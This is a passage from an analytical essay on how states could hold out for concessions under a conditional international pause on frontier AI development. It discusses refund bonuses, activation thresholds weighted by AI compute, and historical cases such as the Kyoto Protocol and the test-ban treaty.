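A reliable court wouldn't be enough to prevent holdup, however, because courts act only when somebody complains of a broken promise. Suppose the five states have promised one another never to improve their offer, and the sixth holds out. The five may all prefer paying 40 to losing 90, and then none of them has a reason to complain if they improve the offer. International law also allows them to change the terms. States that are still negotiating can adopt a new text, and Article 39 of the Vienna Convention allows the parties to a treaty to amend it by agreement. They could use the same power to remove a clause that forbids amendments.

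A bare promise not to renegotiate is therefore worth little, but governments can make renegotiation harder. If five legislatures have already approved a text, any change may have to go back to all of them. Suppose reopening the text would reduce the five's payoff by 20 through delay and lost votes. With even bargaining and v = 10, the sixth state's payment would fall from 40 to 30. This protection covers only the text, so the five could still offer export licences, loans or a security guarantee in a separate deal, and many such deals need no legislative vote.

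Equal treatment might work better for compute allowances. If the treaty gave every signatory any allowance granted to one, a single large training cluster for the sixth state would become six clusters, and little of the pause would be left. The five could then credibly refuse the request, at least until they agreed to waive the rule. A deadline is easier to avoid. A conditional pause might lapse if the sixth state hadn't signed by 1 June, but a pause would be worth nearly as much to the five on 2 June, and they could sign a new agreement.

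The five have a stronger reason to stand firm if they expect to negotiate with other states later, because a reputation for rewarding holdouts would hurt them in those talks too. Officials will worry less about precedent if they see the pause as a single agreement that they must reach at once. Governments can probably make a text harder to reopen and rule out a few kinds of concession, but they probably can't credibly promise that the sixth state's first offer will also be its last.

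### A bonus for signers if the contract fails

Tabarrok added a failure bonus, a payment to everyone who signed if too few others did, and calls the result a dominant assurance contract. If the project needs everyone, a resident who signs gets a good worth more than its price if the others sign, and the bonus if they refuse. Signing is therefore the better choice whatever the resident expects the others to do. The bonus can be tiny, and if everyone reasons this way, the entrepreneur never has to pay it. Tabarrok compares it to a guarantee on bank deposits, which prevents the runs that would trigger a payout.

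He is less optimistic when nobody knows how much others value the good. In one version of the model, each person's valuation is private and equally likely to be anywhere between zero and one. With many people, the entrepreneur's most profitable contract succeeds only about half the time, even when the good costs nothing to produce. Governments considering a pause would be closer to this case than to the flooded town.

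A tiny bonus can bring signers together, but it barely affects holdup. To lower the sixth state's price, the bonus has to improve the five's outside option, as a fallback pause among themselves did in the earlier example. If they would receive B in total when the pause missed its threshold, the sixth signature is worth only V − B to them, and the Nash payment becomes

t = a(V − B) − (1 − a)v.

With v = 10, a bonus of 30 cuts the payment from 40 to 25, as a fallback worth 30 did. The next table varies B, using illustrative values of a = 1/2 and V = 90.

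| Total bonus on failure (B) | Payment if v = 10 | Payment if v = −20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 55 |
| 30 | 25 | 40 |
| 60 | 10 | 25 |
| 80 | 0 | no pause |
| 110 | no pause | no pause |

A bonus of 80 would persuade a willing sixth state to sign without being paid. But if the state would lose 20 by joining, the joint gain from a pause is only 70, so the five do better by letting the pause fail and collecting 80. The five may not know which case they are in, and therefore whether the bonus would remove all the rent or prevent the pause. *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) states a similar limit for crowdfunding. In the paper's model, a project always goes ahead in equilibrium if the bonuses offered don't exceed the project's net value.

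In Tabarrok's model, a signer who would prefer the bonus to the good has little way to get it, because withdrawing would make the contract fail but also forfeit the bonus. Governments can cause failure while leaving their signatures in place, for example by refusing a reasonable request from the sixth state or insulting its negotiators. A reader commenting on *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem* similarly worried that people who sign only for the bonus might try to sabotage the contract.

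A bonus could also make the five try less hard without making them want failure. Hall's *Crowding Out in Public Goods with a Provision Point Technology* compared ordinary fundraising for a shared project with a version in which the government would levy taxes if the fundraising failed. The prospect of a backup reduced voluntary contributions. A bonus also makes failure less painful, though not as much as a replacement pause would.

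### Who could pay for it?

The five can't fund the bonus themselves, because money they pay one another leaves their total unchanged. An outside funder, such as a group of smaller states, would need to put up a sum comparable to what a pause is worth to several major powers, which few could afford.

Even a rich funder would be a new target for holdup, because it would lose B if the pause failed and so would have its own reason to pay for the sixth signature. Suppose the sixth state can bargain with the funder and the five together. The five gain V − B from its signature and the funder saves B, so together they gain V, and the payment returns to 40. The bonus lowers the payment only if the funder can commit to staying out of the negotiations, and the funder would find that promise about as hard to keep as the five would find theirs.

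Money from the sixth state itself would have a larger effect. Suppose every state deposits 30 when talks open, and any state that hasn't signed by a set date forfeits its deposit to those that have. If only the sixth state held out, it would lose 30 and the other five would gain 30 between them. With the usual numbers, the payment it could get for signing would fall to 10. A state that already planned to hold out would be reluctant to make the deposit, but the others would learn of its reluctance before they signed anything.

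Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, argue that entrepreneurs with strong projects are more likely to offer refund bonuses because they run less risk of having to pay them, and that investors therefore take the offer as a sign of quality. An experiment supported the idea. A government that offered to pay the bonus B would similarly show some confidence that the pause would activate. It would also owe the bonus if its own holdup later kept the pause from activating.

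### Experiments on refund bonuses

Zubrickas (2014), in *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*, made the bonus proportional to each contribution. People then compete for bonuses by pledging more, which raises the total to the target. Proportional bonuses can also settle how the cost is divided, which Bagnoli and Lipman left open, by having each person pay according to how much they value the good. When Cason and Zubrickas tested these bonuses in the laboratory, people responded to the incentives broadly as the theory predicts, with some systematic errors.

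Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, made this more like a live campaign. Groups of ten students had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student privately learned what the project was worth to them, between 20 and 100, so the typical project was worth about twice its cost to the group. They could pledge as often as they liked but couldn't withdraw a pledge, and everyone saw the running total. If a campaign fell short, students got their money back. Under some rules they also received a 20% bonus, either on all their pledges or only on those made in the first minute.

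| Rule | Campaigns funded | Average shortfall | Average bonus cost per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 43.5% | 86 | – |
| 20% bonus at any time | 60.5% | 29 | 21 |
| 20% bonus in the first minute only | 67.0% | 50 | 13 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate. The difference between their success rates could easily be chance, but the early bonus cost about 40% less. The size of the bonus also mattered, since only 49% of campaigns succeeded with an early bonus of 10%. Without any bonus, a slow start usually ended in failure, because students who saw others holding back were less likely to pledge later. With a bonus available throughout, students often waited until the last few seconds to pledge and sometimes missed the deadline.

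For a pause, the most useful measurement is when one student could have profitably covered the rest of the cost alone. Cason and colleagues describe what follows as a waiting game over who will pay. Campaigns reached that point 65% of the time without a bonus (median time 88 seconds), 94% with the general bonus (110 seconds) and 89% with the early one (58 seconds). The published counts imply that, among campaigns that reached it, at least a third went unfunded without a bonus, at least 35% with the general bonus and about a quarter or more with the early one.

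These students could only pledge or wait, so none could demand money for making the last needed pledge. Even so, many worthwhile projects failed just because students waited. The owners in the land-sale experiment that Marginal Revolution describes could also only accept or reject an offer. The experiments support using a bonus, especially an early one, to attract the first signatures, but they provide no direct evidence that it would restrain a last signatory who can name a price.

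### From crowdfunding to governments

In the laboratory any student could supply the missing money, but some members of an AI pause may be irreplaceable. States would also have to create and trust a body to hold the pledges, set the deadline and pay the refunds, as a crowdfunding platform does. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) extends the case for these contracts to bridges, harbours and canals, but concedes that fleets and armies, which an AI pause more closely resembles, may need different institutions.

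Another difficulty is that a refund may not restore a participant's original position. In *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts*, Cashman (2026) points out that returning a deposit can't make signers anonymous again once their identities are public. The paper considers a controversial letter that one person will sign alone, a second will sign if it has two names in total, a third if it has three, and two more if it has five. If signatures appear as they arrive, the letter stalls at three, but an administrator can get to five by collecting the last two in secret and publishing them together.

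A government that signs a conditional pause also shows its rivals that it is worried enough about AI to stop, and shows its own companies that it might halt them. It can't take this information back if the pause never activates, and the next round of bargaining may go worse for it. Secret signatures would limit what others learn. They would also make it harder for a state to know that its signature was the last one needed, and so to demand concessions for it. But legislatures usually debate and approve treaties in public, and secrecy would do little to prevent holdup in a treaty that needed only two signatures, since either state could guess that its own was essential.

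A crowdfunding backer pays once, but members of a pause must keep restraining their laboratories for as long as it lasts. If the pause would collapse without the sixth state, the others still need that state after it signs. It could join on fixed terms, without being paid, and threaten to leave a year later unless the others gave it the 40 it might have demanded at the start.

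## How the threshold rule decides which states can hold out

The sixth state in these examples has leverage because the rule requires its signature. Under a different rule, it might be one of several governments that could supply the last signature. Simple arithmetic shows when this is the case.

Give every state a weight. The weight may be 1 for each state, or a share of something such as the world's AI computing power. Let W be the combined weight of all the willing states, w the weight of one of them, and T the activation threshold. The state is irreplaceable when

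W − w < T,

because the other willing states then fall short without it. In other words, a state is irreplaceable when its weight exceeds W − T, the slack in the rule. If W is below T, the pause can't activate and no single signature is worth paying for.

"Willing" covers any state that would join if the others met its costs, so W includes states that practise holdup but not those that sincerely refuse. In the earlier case of eight willing states and an any-six rule, the slack is two and no state is irreplaceable. If two of the eight stop being willing, each of the other six becomes irreplaceable, even though the rule and those six states' views have not changed.

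The test also applies to blocs. Two states that each weigh less than the slack may together exceed it, in which case they can hold out jointly if each trusts the other not to sign separately.

### Head counts, weighted shares and named lists

If the threshold is a number of states, each state counts equally, so either every willing state is irreplaceable or none is. One willing state more than the threshold requires is enough to remove every state's leverage. According to Kohnz (2006), in *Ratification quotas in international agreements*, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty needed 60 ratifications from 139 signatories. If all the signatories were willing to ratify, 79 could have dropped out without stopping the treaty from taking effect.

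A threshold set as a weighted share gives leverage to large states first. Suppose four willing states hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the total. At a threshold of 65%, the slack is 35 points, so only the largest state is irreplaceable. At 75%, the slack is 25 points, so the second-largest is irreplaceable too.

When a treaty names the states that must join, each of them is irreplaceable, however small it is. An unlisted state has no leverage because its ratification isn't needed. Many treaties mix types of threshold rule. The whaling convention, as Kohnz describes it, needed ratification by six of its fourteen signatories, and those six had to include the Netherlands, Norway, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. Those five were irreplaceable, but any of the other nine could supply the sixth ratification. The Kyoto Protocol required both a minimum number of states and a minimum share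 of emissions. When a rule has two requirements, a state is irreplaceable if the others would fail at least one of them without it.

### The Paris Agreement and the test ban treaty

Article 21 of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change required ratification by at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Nearly all of the 196 parties to the talks supported the text, so the agreement could take effect without about 140 of them, as long as those that stayed out produced no more than 45% of emissions. The UN's list of emissions gave China about 20% and the United States about 18%, so the agreement could have taken effect even if both had refused. If Russia, with about 7.5%, had also refused, the agreement would have been blocked.

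India produced about 4% of the emissions counted toward the Paris Agreement's 55% threshold. In June 2016, after the Nuclear Suppliers Group (a club of states that controls trade in nuclear technology) failed to admit India, India's foreign ministry said an early decision in its favour would have let the country move forward on the agreement. The other states could reach 55% without India, so this hint gave them little reason to make concessions. India ratified on 2 October, still outside the group, and the agreement took effect a month later. The slack in the threshold probably wasn't the only reason this happened so quickly. States also set their own emissions targets under the agreement, so joining demanded much less of them than halting frontier AI would.

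The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. It opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) explains that, under Article XIV, the treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of these ratifications. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* says the listed states are the members of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, that had nuclear power or research reactors.

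By April 2026 the treaty had 178 ratifications, according to NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. That would meet almost any threshold based only on the number of ratifications, but nine of the 44 required states have still not ratified, according to a joint statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

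India had objected to being on the list. It said during the negotiations that it would not sign a test ban without a timetable for nuclear disarmament. An early draft tied entry into force to the states that would host monitoring stations, so India withdrew its stations from the planned network. The negotiators then switched to the reactor criterion, which put India back on the list. Indian diplomats argued that a treaty could not impose conditions on a state that had not consented to it. India blocked agreement in Geneva, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

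Britain, China and Russia had pressed for a strict rule because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel could still test. The list formally prevented free riding, but it included a state that had already refused, so W was below T from the start.

With nine ratifications missing, no state is pivotal, because the treaty would still not take effect if one more ratified. Supporters therefore have little reason to offer much for any single ratification, and each absent government can point to the other eight. Russia did roughly that when it revoked its 2000 ratification in November 2023, raising the number missing from eight to nine. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Moscow cited the American failure to ratify. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Under a rule that allows no missing ratifications, every state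 that has ratified remains irreplaceable until the treaty takes effect, and can set it back by revoking its ratification.

The supporters have meanwhile paid for a worldwide system to detect nuclear explosions, much like the early signatories to a pause who build an inspection system before the last states join. The organisation that runs this system still called bringing the treaty into force a central priority in its report on 2025 (CTBTO, 2026).

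A threshold usually governs only the start of a treaty. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty doesn't end merely because its membership falls below the number that brought it into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A pause that needed six states to begin would remain legally in force if the sixth left a year later. The remaining five might want a clause that released them if that happened, but it would make the sixth state irreplaceable for as long as the pause lasted.

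### Which states would AI computing power make irreplaceable?

Computing power is an obvious way to weight states in an AI pause, since training frontier models takes so much of it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries.

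The illustrative table applies the irreplaceability test to these shares. "Half of the rest" means states that hold 9 of the remaining 18 points.

| Willing states | US irreplaceable if T is above | China irreplaceable if T is above | No pause possible if T is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 28% | 90% | 100% |
| US, China and half of the rest | 19% | 81% | 91% |
| US and China only | 10% | 72% | 82% |

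If every state is willing, a threshold of 28% or less makes neither the United States nor China irreplaceable. Between 28% and 90%, only the United States is irreplaceable. Above 90% both are, so China is never irreplaceable unless the United States is too.

If the threshold T is 72% or lower, the United States could activate the pause by itself. A threshold of half the world's AI compute, for example, would bind American laboratories as soon as the United States ratified, even if no other country took part. To protect early signers from being bound alone, a drafter would have to require a minimum number of states or set T above 72%.

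At an 85% threshold, the United States needs partners, but China isn't irreplaceable if everyone else is willing, because the United States and the rest hold 90% of the compute. If half of the rest refuse, the United States and its remaining partners have only 81%, and China becomes irreplaceable. Refusals by states with modest amounts of compute can therefore give China leverage it wouldn't otherwise have.

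A threshold of 91% of compute would require China from the start. But it would also let other states that together held more than 9% of compute block the pause, even after the United States and China had signed. The rule could require both countries more directly by naming them and asking for a modest number of other states. Amodei's condition that a pause include China names one state in this way, and no plausible weighting by compute would reproduce it without side effects.

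China's share is also hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of China's total. The world total was 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). By a rough calculation, the smuggling range alone would put China's share at about 9% to 17%, so China would become irreplaceable at a threshold somewhere between about 83% and 91%.

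The shares also change over time. An older split in MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) gave the United States 75% and China 15%, which would have made China irreplaceable at any threshold above 85%. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the United States acquired 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. A treaty that used current shares would reward a government for building data centres while the others were ratifying, so its drafters would probably want to base the weights on shares at a past date.

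### Other weights empower other states

Counting chips instead of measuring their performance raises China's share from about 10% to 18% because, as 何 explains, China relies more on weaker chips. Under a chip count, a threshold above 82% could not be met without China. Chinese negotiators would therefore have reason to prefer that measure, although it may overstate how useful a large number of slow chips is for training a frontier model.

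The threshold could also be based on who owns the compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. All five are American, but some of their data centres are abroad, so the rule would have to specify whether a cluster in Malaysia counts towards Malaysia or the United States. The choice can change a country's weight a great deal. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements. They link Switzerland to nine of these by company headquarters but only one by territory, while Vietnam has one by headquarters and four by territory. They add that neither link is enough to establish government control. A pause would need that control, because a state's signature is worth little if the state can't stop the machines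 counted towards its weight.

If states were weighted by chip production, Taiwan would have nearly all the weight and could block a pause at almost any threshold. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, would be unlikely to accept a rule that treated Taiwan as a state with a veto.

A treaty might instead weight states by their supply of particular chip inputs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three: advanced logic wafers, advanced packaging, and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. TSMC supplies the first two, but South Korean companies lead in memory, so giving weight to memory would make it easier for South Korea to hold out.

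| Measure | State | Share | Irreplaceable if T is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | United States | 72% | 28% |
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | China | 10% | 90% |
| New AI compute, first half of 2026 | United States | 78% | 22% |
| Number of AI chips | China | 18% | 82% |
| Production of leading AI chips | Taiwan | nearly 100% | close to 0% |

*All rows assume that every state is willing.*

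Chip producers matter to a pause mainly because they can cut off supply, but they can't stop a laboratory that already has its chips. A threshold weighted by chip production could therefore activate a pause that included the main suppliers but not the main developers.

### Why would governments accept a threshold?

Environmental economists have asked why governments that would like to free ride agree to a rule that makes free riding harder. In a simple model by Kohnz, each country that pollutes gains a benefit but does 1 unit of harm to every country, including itself. With ten countries and a benefit of 4, each country ends up with 4 − 10 = −6 if all pollute and zero if all stop. No country stops alone, because it would lose the benefit of 4 and avoid only 1 unit of harm.

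A ratification quota is a threshold for the number of countries that ratify. With ten countries and a quota of ten, a country that refuses brings back full pollution and gets −6, so it ratifies. If the quota is seven and the other nine ratify, it can refuse and get 3, because it keeps its benefit of 4 and suffers only its own harm of 1. Ratifying would give it zero. For this case, Kohnz concludes that the best quota is 100%.

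The answer is different when some countries gain more from polluting than the whole world loses, say 12 against 10. These countries won't ratify, so a quota of 100% fails if even one of them exists. Kohnz finds that the best quota is then the smallest one at which the low-benefit countries will still ratify. In the example it must be higher than four, because when four countries stop together, each avoids 4 in losses, exactly what it gives up by stopping. Each needs to gain more than that to offset the risk of ratifying when the treaty would have gone ahead without it. In an AI pause, the corresponding governments are those that value continued development more than everyone's combined losses from it. If drafters suspect that such governments exist, requiring unanimity is unwise.

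In Kohnz's model, each country knows its own benefit when it decides whether to ratify, but not the others'. If some countries have very high benefits and countries decide one after another, the early decisions reveal information that leads some low-benefit countries to stay out. The expected total gain is then lower than if all countries decide at once.

An earlier study by Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) simulated countries whose positions vary along a continuous range, so that only those above some cut-off ratify. According to Kohnz, the best quota, as a proportion of all countries, barely changed with the number of countries or the cost parameter, but it did change with the distribution of benefits. This is a problem for an AI pause, because drafters probably know least about how much each government expects to gain from a halt.

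In Kohnz's model the countries choose the quota themselves, and they agree on it because none of them yet knows its own benefit. In Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice's 2009 model, countries also set the minimum membership before deciding whether to join. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011) report in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* that this raises participation. Countries accept the rule because it limits others' free riding as well as their own. Some countries can still remain outside the coalition.

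These models leave out side payments, and Kohnz does so explicitly. Once the quota is set, a country can ratify or refuse but can't ask for anything in return, so the models' case for high quotas, like the theory of assurance contracts, doesn't account for holdup.

### Bargaining over the rule itself

States also negotiate the threshold itself. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2014), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, study unequal countries that choose the participation rule before deciding whether to join. Full participation would be efficient, but they find equilibria in which the rule allows at least one country to free ride. This can happen when a country uses its bargaining power in the negotiation over the rule to avoid being required.

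A state may therefore want the drafters to leave it off the list if it expects the others to go ahead anyway, since it can then free ride. It may want to be on the list if it expects to bargain over its signature. India wanted to be left off in 1996, although it was resisting pressure to sign and not trying to profit from other states' restraint.

In AI talks, the same contest could take the form of a technical dispute. A government might argue for counting chips, for an older baseline year or for assigning clusters to their owners because it wants accuracy or because it wants a veto. Negotiators can easily check whether a proposed measure would give it a veto by running the irreplaceability test under that measure. A government that wins a concession at this stage may also look less extortionate than one that demands export licences the day before activation.

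### When people blocked coalitions that would have paid them

McEvoy and colleagues tested minimum membership rules on 72 people in fixed groups of six, who played for 20 rounds. Each person started a round with 10 in laboratory money and could join a coalition at a cost of 10. In the simplest version, each member's contribution gave each person in the group 4.5, whether or not they had joined.

Each round began with a one-minute vote on the minimum coalition size, from one to six members. People could see the others' current votes and change their own until time ran out. The size with the most votes became the rule. In the next minute, each person made an irreversible choice about whether to join, while a live display showed how many others had joined, refused or not yet decided. A person could therefore tell when the coalition would fail without them. If too few joined, nobody contributed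 and everyone kept 10.

Some groups gained from every contribution, so the best coalition had all six members. Other groups gained only from the first three, so the best coalition had three members, leaving three free riders. The table shows one person's earnings.

| Best coalition size | No coalition | Member of three | Outsider when three join | Member of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 10 | 13.5 | 23.5 | 27 |
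| Three | 10 | 13.5 | 23.5 | 13.5 |

In the three-member case, joining pays 13.5 whether three people join or all six do, but in a coalition of three, the outsiders get 23.5. A person who cared only about money would join either coalition if it would otherwise fail.

In two other treatments, half of each group got a return of 5 per contribution and the other half got 4. The unequal returns made no clear difference, so the results below combine the equal and unequal versions.

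| Result | Six members best | Three members best |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the best size | 61.1% | 43.1% |
| Rounds that adopted the best size as the rule | 86 of 120 | 59 of 120 |
| Best coalition formed after its adoption | 82 of 86 | 28 of 59 |
| Rounds with a coalition of any size | 85.0% | 47.5% |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

When the best result required everyone to take part, the rule worked very well. McEvoy and colleagues compare the 87.5% with 22% to 60.5in similar experiments that had no minimum membership rule. When the best result left room for free riders, many groups avoided that result. They adopted a six-member rule in 31 of 120 rounds, even though the last three contributions achieved nothing. A full coalition formed in 22 of those 31 rounds.

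The three-member rule failed in 31 of the 59 rounds that used it. In 29 of these failures, the person who blocked the coalition had voted for a minimum of three or more. Eleven had voted for a larger minimum, which suggests that they objected to free riders from the start. The other eighteen had voted for the three-member minimum.

McEvoy and colleagues explain this by a dislike of earning less than others. In their model, a person's payoff is their own earnings minus α times the average amount by which the others are ahead, where α measures how much the person minds being behind. In a coalition of three, three of the five other people are ahead by 10, so the average gap is 6 and joining is worth 13.5 − 6α. Anyone with α above about 0.58 would rather let the coalition fail and earn 10. Such a person may still vote for a three-member rule, hoping that three others will join and leave them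 outside with 23.5. If fewer than three others join, they refuse to join too.

Because the groups stayed the same from round to round, someone who blocked a coalition in round 5 might instead have been teaching the others to do the joining in round 6, which would be closer to holdup. But people still often blocked profitable coalitions in a later version that reshuffled the groups between rounds, so this can't be the whole explanation.

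Players in these games could not ask for side payments, and members could see on the screen how much worse off they were than outsiders. Governments could not make this comparison as exactly, but they would probably resent the difference more, since a rival that keeps its laboratories running gains military and economic power. A legislature might reject a pause that was good for its country because the pause was better for a competitor. W would then depend on T, and a drafter who lowers the threshold to create slack may find that some states were willing only because the higher threshold prevented free riding.

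A government gains by being the last to sign when there are no spare places, but when there are some, it may also gain by being among the first to announce that it won't sign. In *Not It*, McEvoy reports an experiment in which people could opt out of a coalition, and they hurried to do so when free riding was more profitable.

### The price of a lower threshold

A pause that activates exactly at T leaves up to 100% − T of the chosen weight outside. With a threshold of 91% of compute, at most 9% would remain unrestrained. With a threshold of 80%, the United States could get the 8 points it lacks from China or from other countries. China would lose its veto, but the pause might begin with all of China's compute still running. China's 10% share of the world's compute may understate the problem, because Scher and colleagues' estimate that China could catch up in six months concerned how close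 its laboratories were to the frontier, not how many chips the country owned.

In the bargaining formula, how much a lower threshold reduces the sixth state's payment depends on what a pause without that state is worth to the other five. With V = 90, v = 10 and even bargaining, the sixth state received 40 when it was irreplaceable. If a lower threshold lets the other five pause without it, and that smaller pause is worth 30 to them, the payment falls to 25, as it did with the earlier fallback. If the smaller pause is worth only 5 to them, because the missing state is a leading developer, the payment falls only to 37.5, even though the rule no longer requires that state's signature.

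The earlier fallback was also worth nothing to the state left out. A smaller AI pause might be worth a good deal to it, since it could free ride. Let F be what the smaller pause is worth to the five and g what it is worth to the sixth state. The payment that brings the sixth state in is then

t = a(V − F) − (1 − a)(v − g).

With F = 30 and g = 10, the payment is 30 instead of 25. With g = 30 it is back to 40, the amount the state could demand when it was irreplaceable. Half of that now compensates the state for giving up its free ride, so the rent has fallen to 20, but the five pay just as much. A lower threshold saves them the most when the state they can do without has little frontier development to continue, and much less when that state is China or the United States.

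## Three cases: Kyoto, START I and NATO enlargement

A state can become irreplaceable because another state leaves. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set greenhouse gas limits for industrialised countries. Without the United States, the treaty could not take effect unless Russia ratified it. Russia did so more than three and a half years later. In that time the other parties gave it a larger allowance for its forests, and the European Union agreed terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization.

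Two other cases look similar. Ukraine bargained over the START I nuclear arms treaty in the early 1990s, and Turkey and Hungary held up Sweden's entry into NATO until 2024. In all three cases, a state whose consent was necessary received something of value, but it is much harder to show that the state wouldn't have received it anyway.

### How Kyoto came to depend on Russia

Article 25 of the Kyoto Protocol required ratification by 55 parties to the UN climate convention. These had to include industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. UNFCCC's *Decisions Adopted by the Conference of the Parties* (1997) lists the shares used for this second threshold. The United States had 36.1%, Russia 17.4%, Japan 8.5%, Germany 7.4%, Canada 3.3% and Australia 2.1%. Ukraine and a few others were not on the list, so their ratifications added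 nothing to the 55%.

| Willing industrialised countries | Combined share | Slack above 55% | Irreplaceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 45 points | None |
| All except the United States | 63.9% | 8.9 points | Russia |
| All except the United States and Australia | 61.8% | 6.8 points | Russia, Japan, Germany |
| All except the United States and Russia | 46.5% | None | No treaty possible |

With every country willing, even the American share was smaller than the slack. Once the United States left, Russia's share was nearly twice the remaining slack. The treaty could still have taken effect without Japan, but only by about a third of a percentage point. The remaining countries would have held 55.3%, and either Canada or Australia could then have blocked it. Down To Earth's *Rescued or doomed* reported in 2001 that the protocol needed Russia, plus either Japan or both Canada and Australia.

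Australia announced in June 2002 that it would not ratify. That made Japan and Germany irreplaceable too, but Japan had ratified the day before and Germany the previous week, so neither could withhold ratification.

The EU's fifteen members had about 24% between them, so as a bloc they could also have blocked the treaty after the American withdrawal. They got no concessions for ratifying and made most of the concessions to others. A veto gives a government little bargaining leverage when everyone knows it is desperate for the agreement.

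The table's first row assumes that the United States was willing to ratify before 2001, which is doubtful. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that bound the United States without also binding developing countries. If American ratification was never likely, Russia was irreplaceable all along, but other governments did not have to bargain on that basis until Bush ruled it out.

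### The forest allowance

Forests absorb carbon dioxide, and in 2001 governments were still negotiating how much of this absorption a country could count towards its emissions target. At talks in Bonn that July, they set a separate limit for each country. Russia could count up to 17.63 million tonnes of carbon a year from forest management, Japan 13 million and Canada 12 million. *Striking a New Deal on Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, described Japan, Canada and Australia as "cashing in on their new indispensability". Russia tried to reopen the agreement after the ministers had gone home, and delayed its adoption by nearly two days.

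Russia tried again at Marrakech in November and won a higher limit. A draft decision, UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001), would have raised it to 25 million tonnes. The final version, UNFCCC's *Décision 12/CP.7* (2001), raised it to 33 million and attributed the old figure to an error. In *COP-7*, a report for a campaign group, Smith called the demand blackmail and wrote that the EU at first refused it but gave way to secure an agreement that countries would ratify. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental talks, concluded that Russia got its new limit "through sheer belligerence", and that Russia, Japan, Australia and Canada had used the need for their ratifications to weaken the rules.

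Holdup may not explain all of this generosity. The National Interest's *Bonn Voyage* points out that the EU could be generous to Japan and Canada because it no longer had to satisfy the United States, whose demands for forest credits were much larger. This explains the Bonn agreement well, but not why Russia's limit nearly doubled at Marrakech four months later, since the United States had left before both meetings. The Marrakech increase is the clearest case of a concession that Russia got because of its position.

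It was also a small one. The extra 15.4 million tonnes of carbon equals about 56 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 2.4% of Russia's 1990 emissions. Russia's Kyoto target was to stay at the 1990 level, and its emissions had fallen by around 30% after the Soviet economy collapsed. By a rough calculation, it already had a surplus of some 700 million tonnes a year that it could sell to other countries. Russia had secured its target in 1997, when the threshold gave it no veto.

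The American withdrawal also made Russia's surplus emission credits less valuable, because the United States would have been the biggest buyer. Henry and Sundstrom (2007), in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol*, cite estimates from 2001 that Russia could earn $4 billion to $35 billion a year from selling credits. By 2004 the estimates had dropped to between $150 million and $2 billion. The withdrawal therefore reduced Russia's own gain from the treaty as well as making Russia irreplaceable. In the Nash bargaining formula, this smaller gain is a second reason for the payment to Russia to rise.

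The concessions to Japan had a similar effect. Japan's generous forest allowance meant it needed to buy fewer credits, so Russia lost part of another market. The EU's concessions to one holdout had made the treaty less attractive to Russia, the next one.

### The WTO deal

The EU approved the protocol on 31 May 2002. At a summit in Johannesburg that September, the Russian prime minister said Russia would ratify "in the very near future", but it did not do so for more than two years.

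Two prominent Russians spoke against ratification throughout. Yuri Izrael, a leading climate scientist, doubted that human emissions were causing much warming. Andrei Illarionov, President Vladimir Putin's economic adviser, said that each 1% of economic growth would bring 2% more carbon dioxide, so Russia would soon have to stop growing or start buying credits. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya, in *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol*, show that he was wrong, since Russia's economy grew by 30% between 1998 and 2003 while its emissions grew much more slowly.

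Henry and Sundstrom interviewed fourteen people in Moscow and Washington about the decision. They concluded that Putin had near-total control over it, and that he let the critics keep speaking because uncertainty about Russia's intentions would bring better offers. This fits the laboratory finding that a bluff works only if some people really would refuse. Illarionov attacked the protocol even after Russia had ratified it, which suggests he was sincere, and his sincerity would have made Putin's hesitation more convincing.

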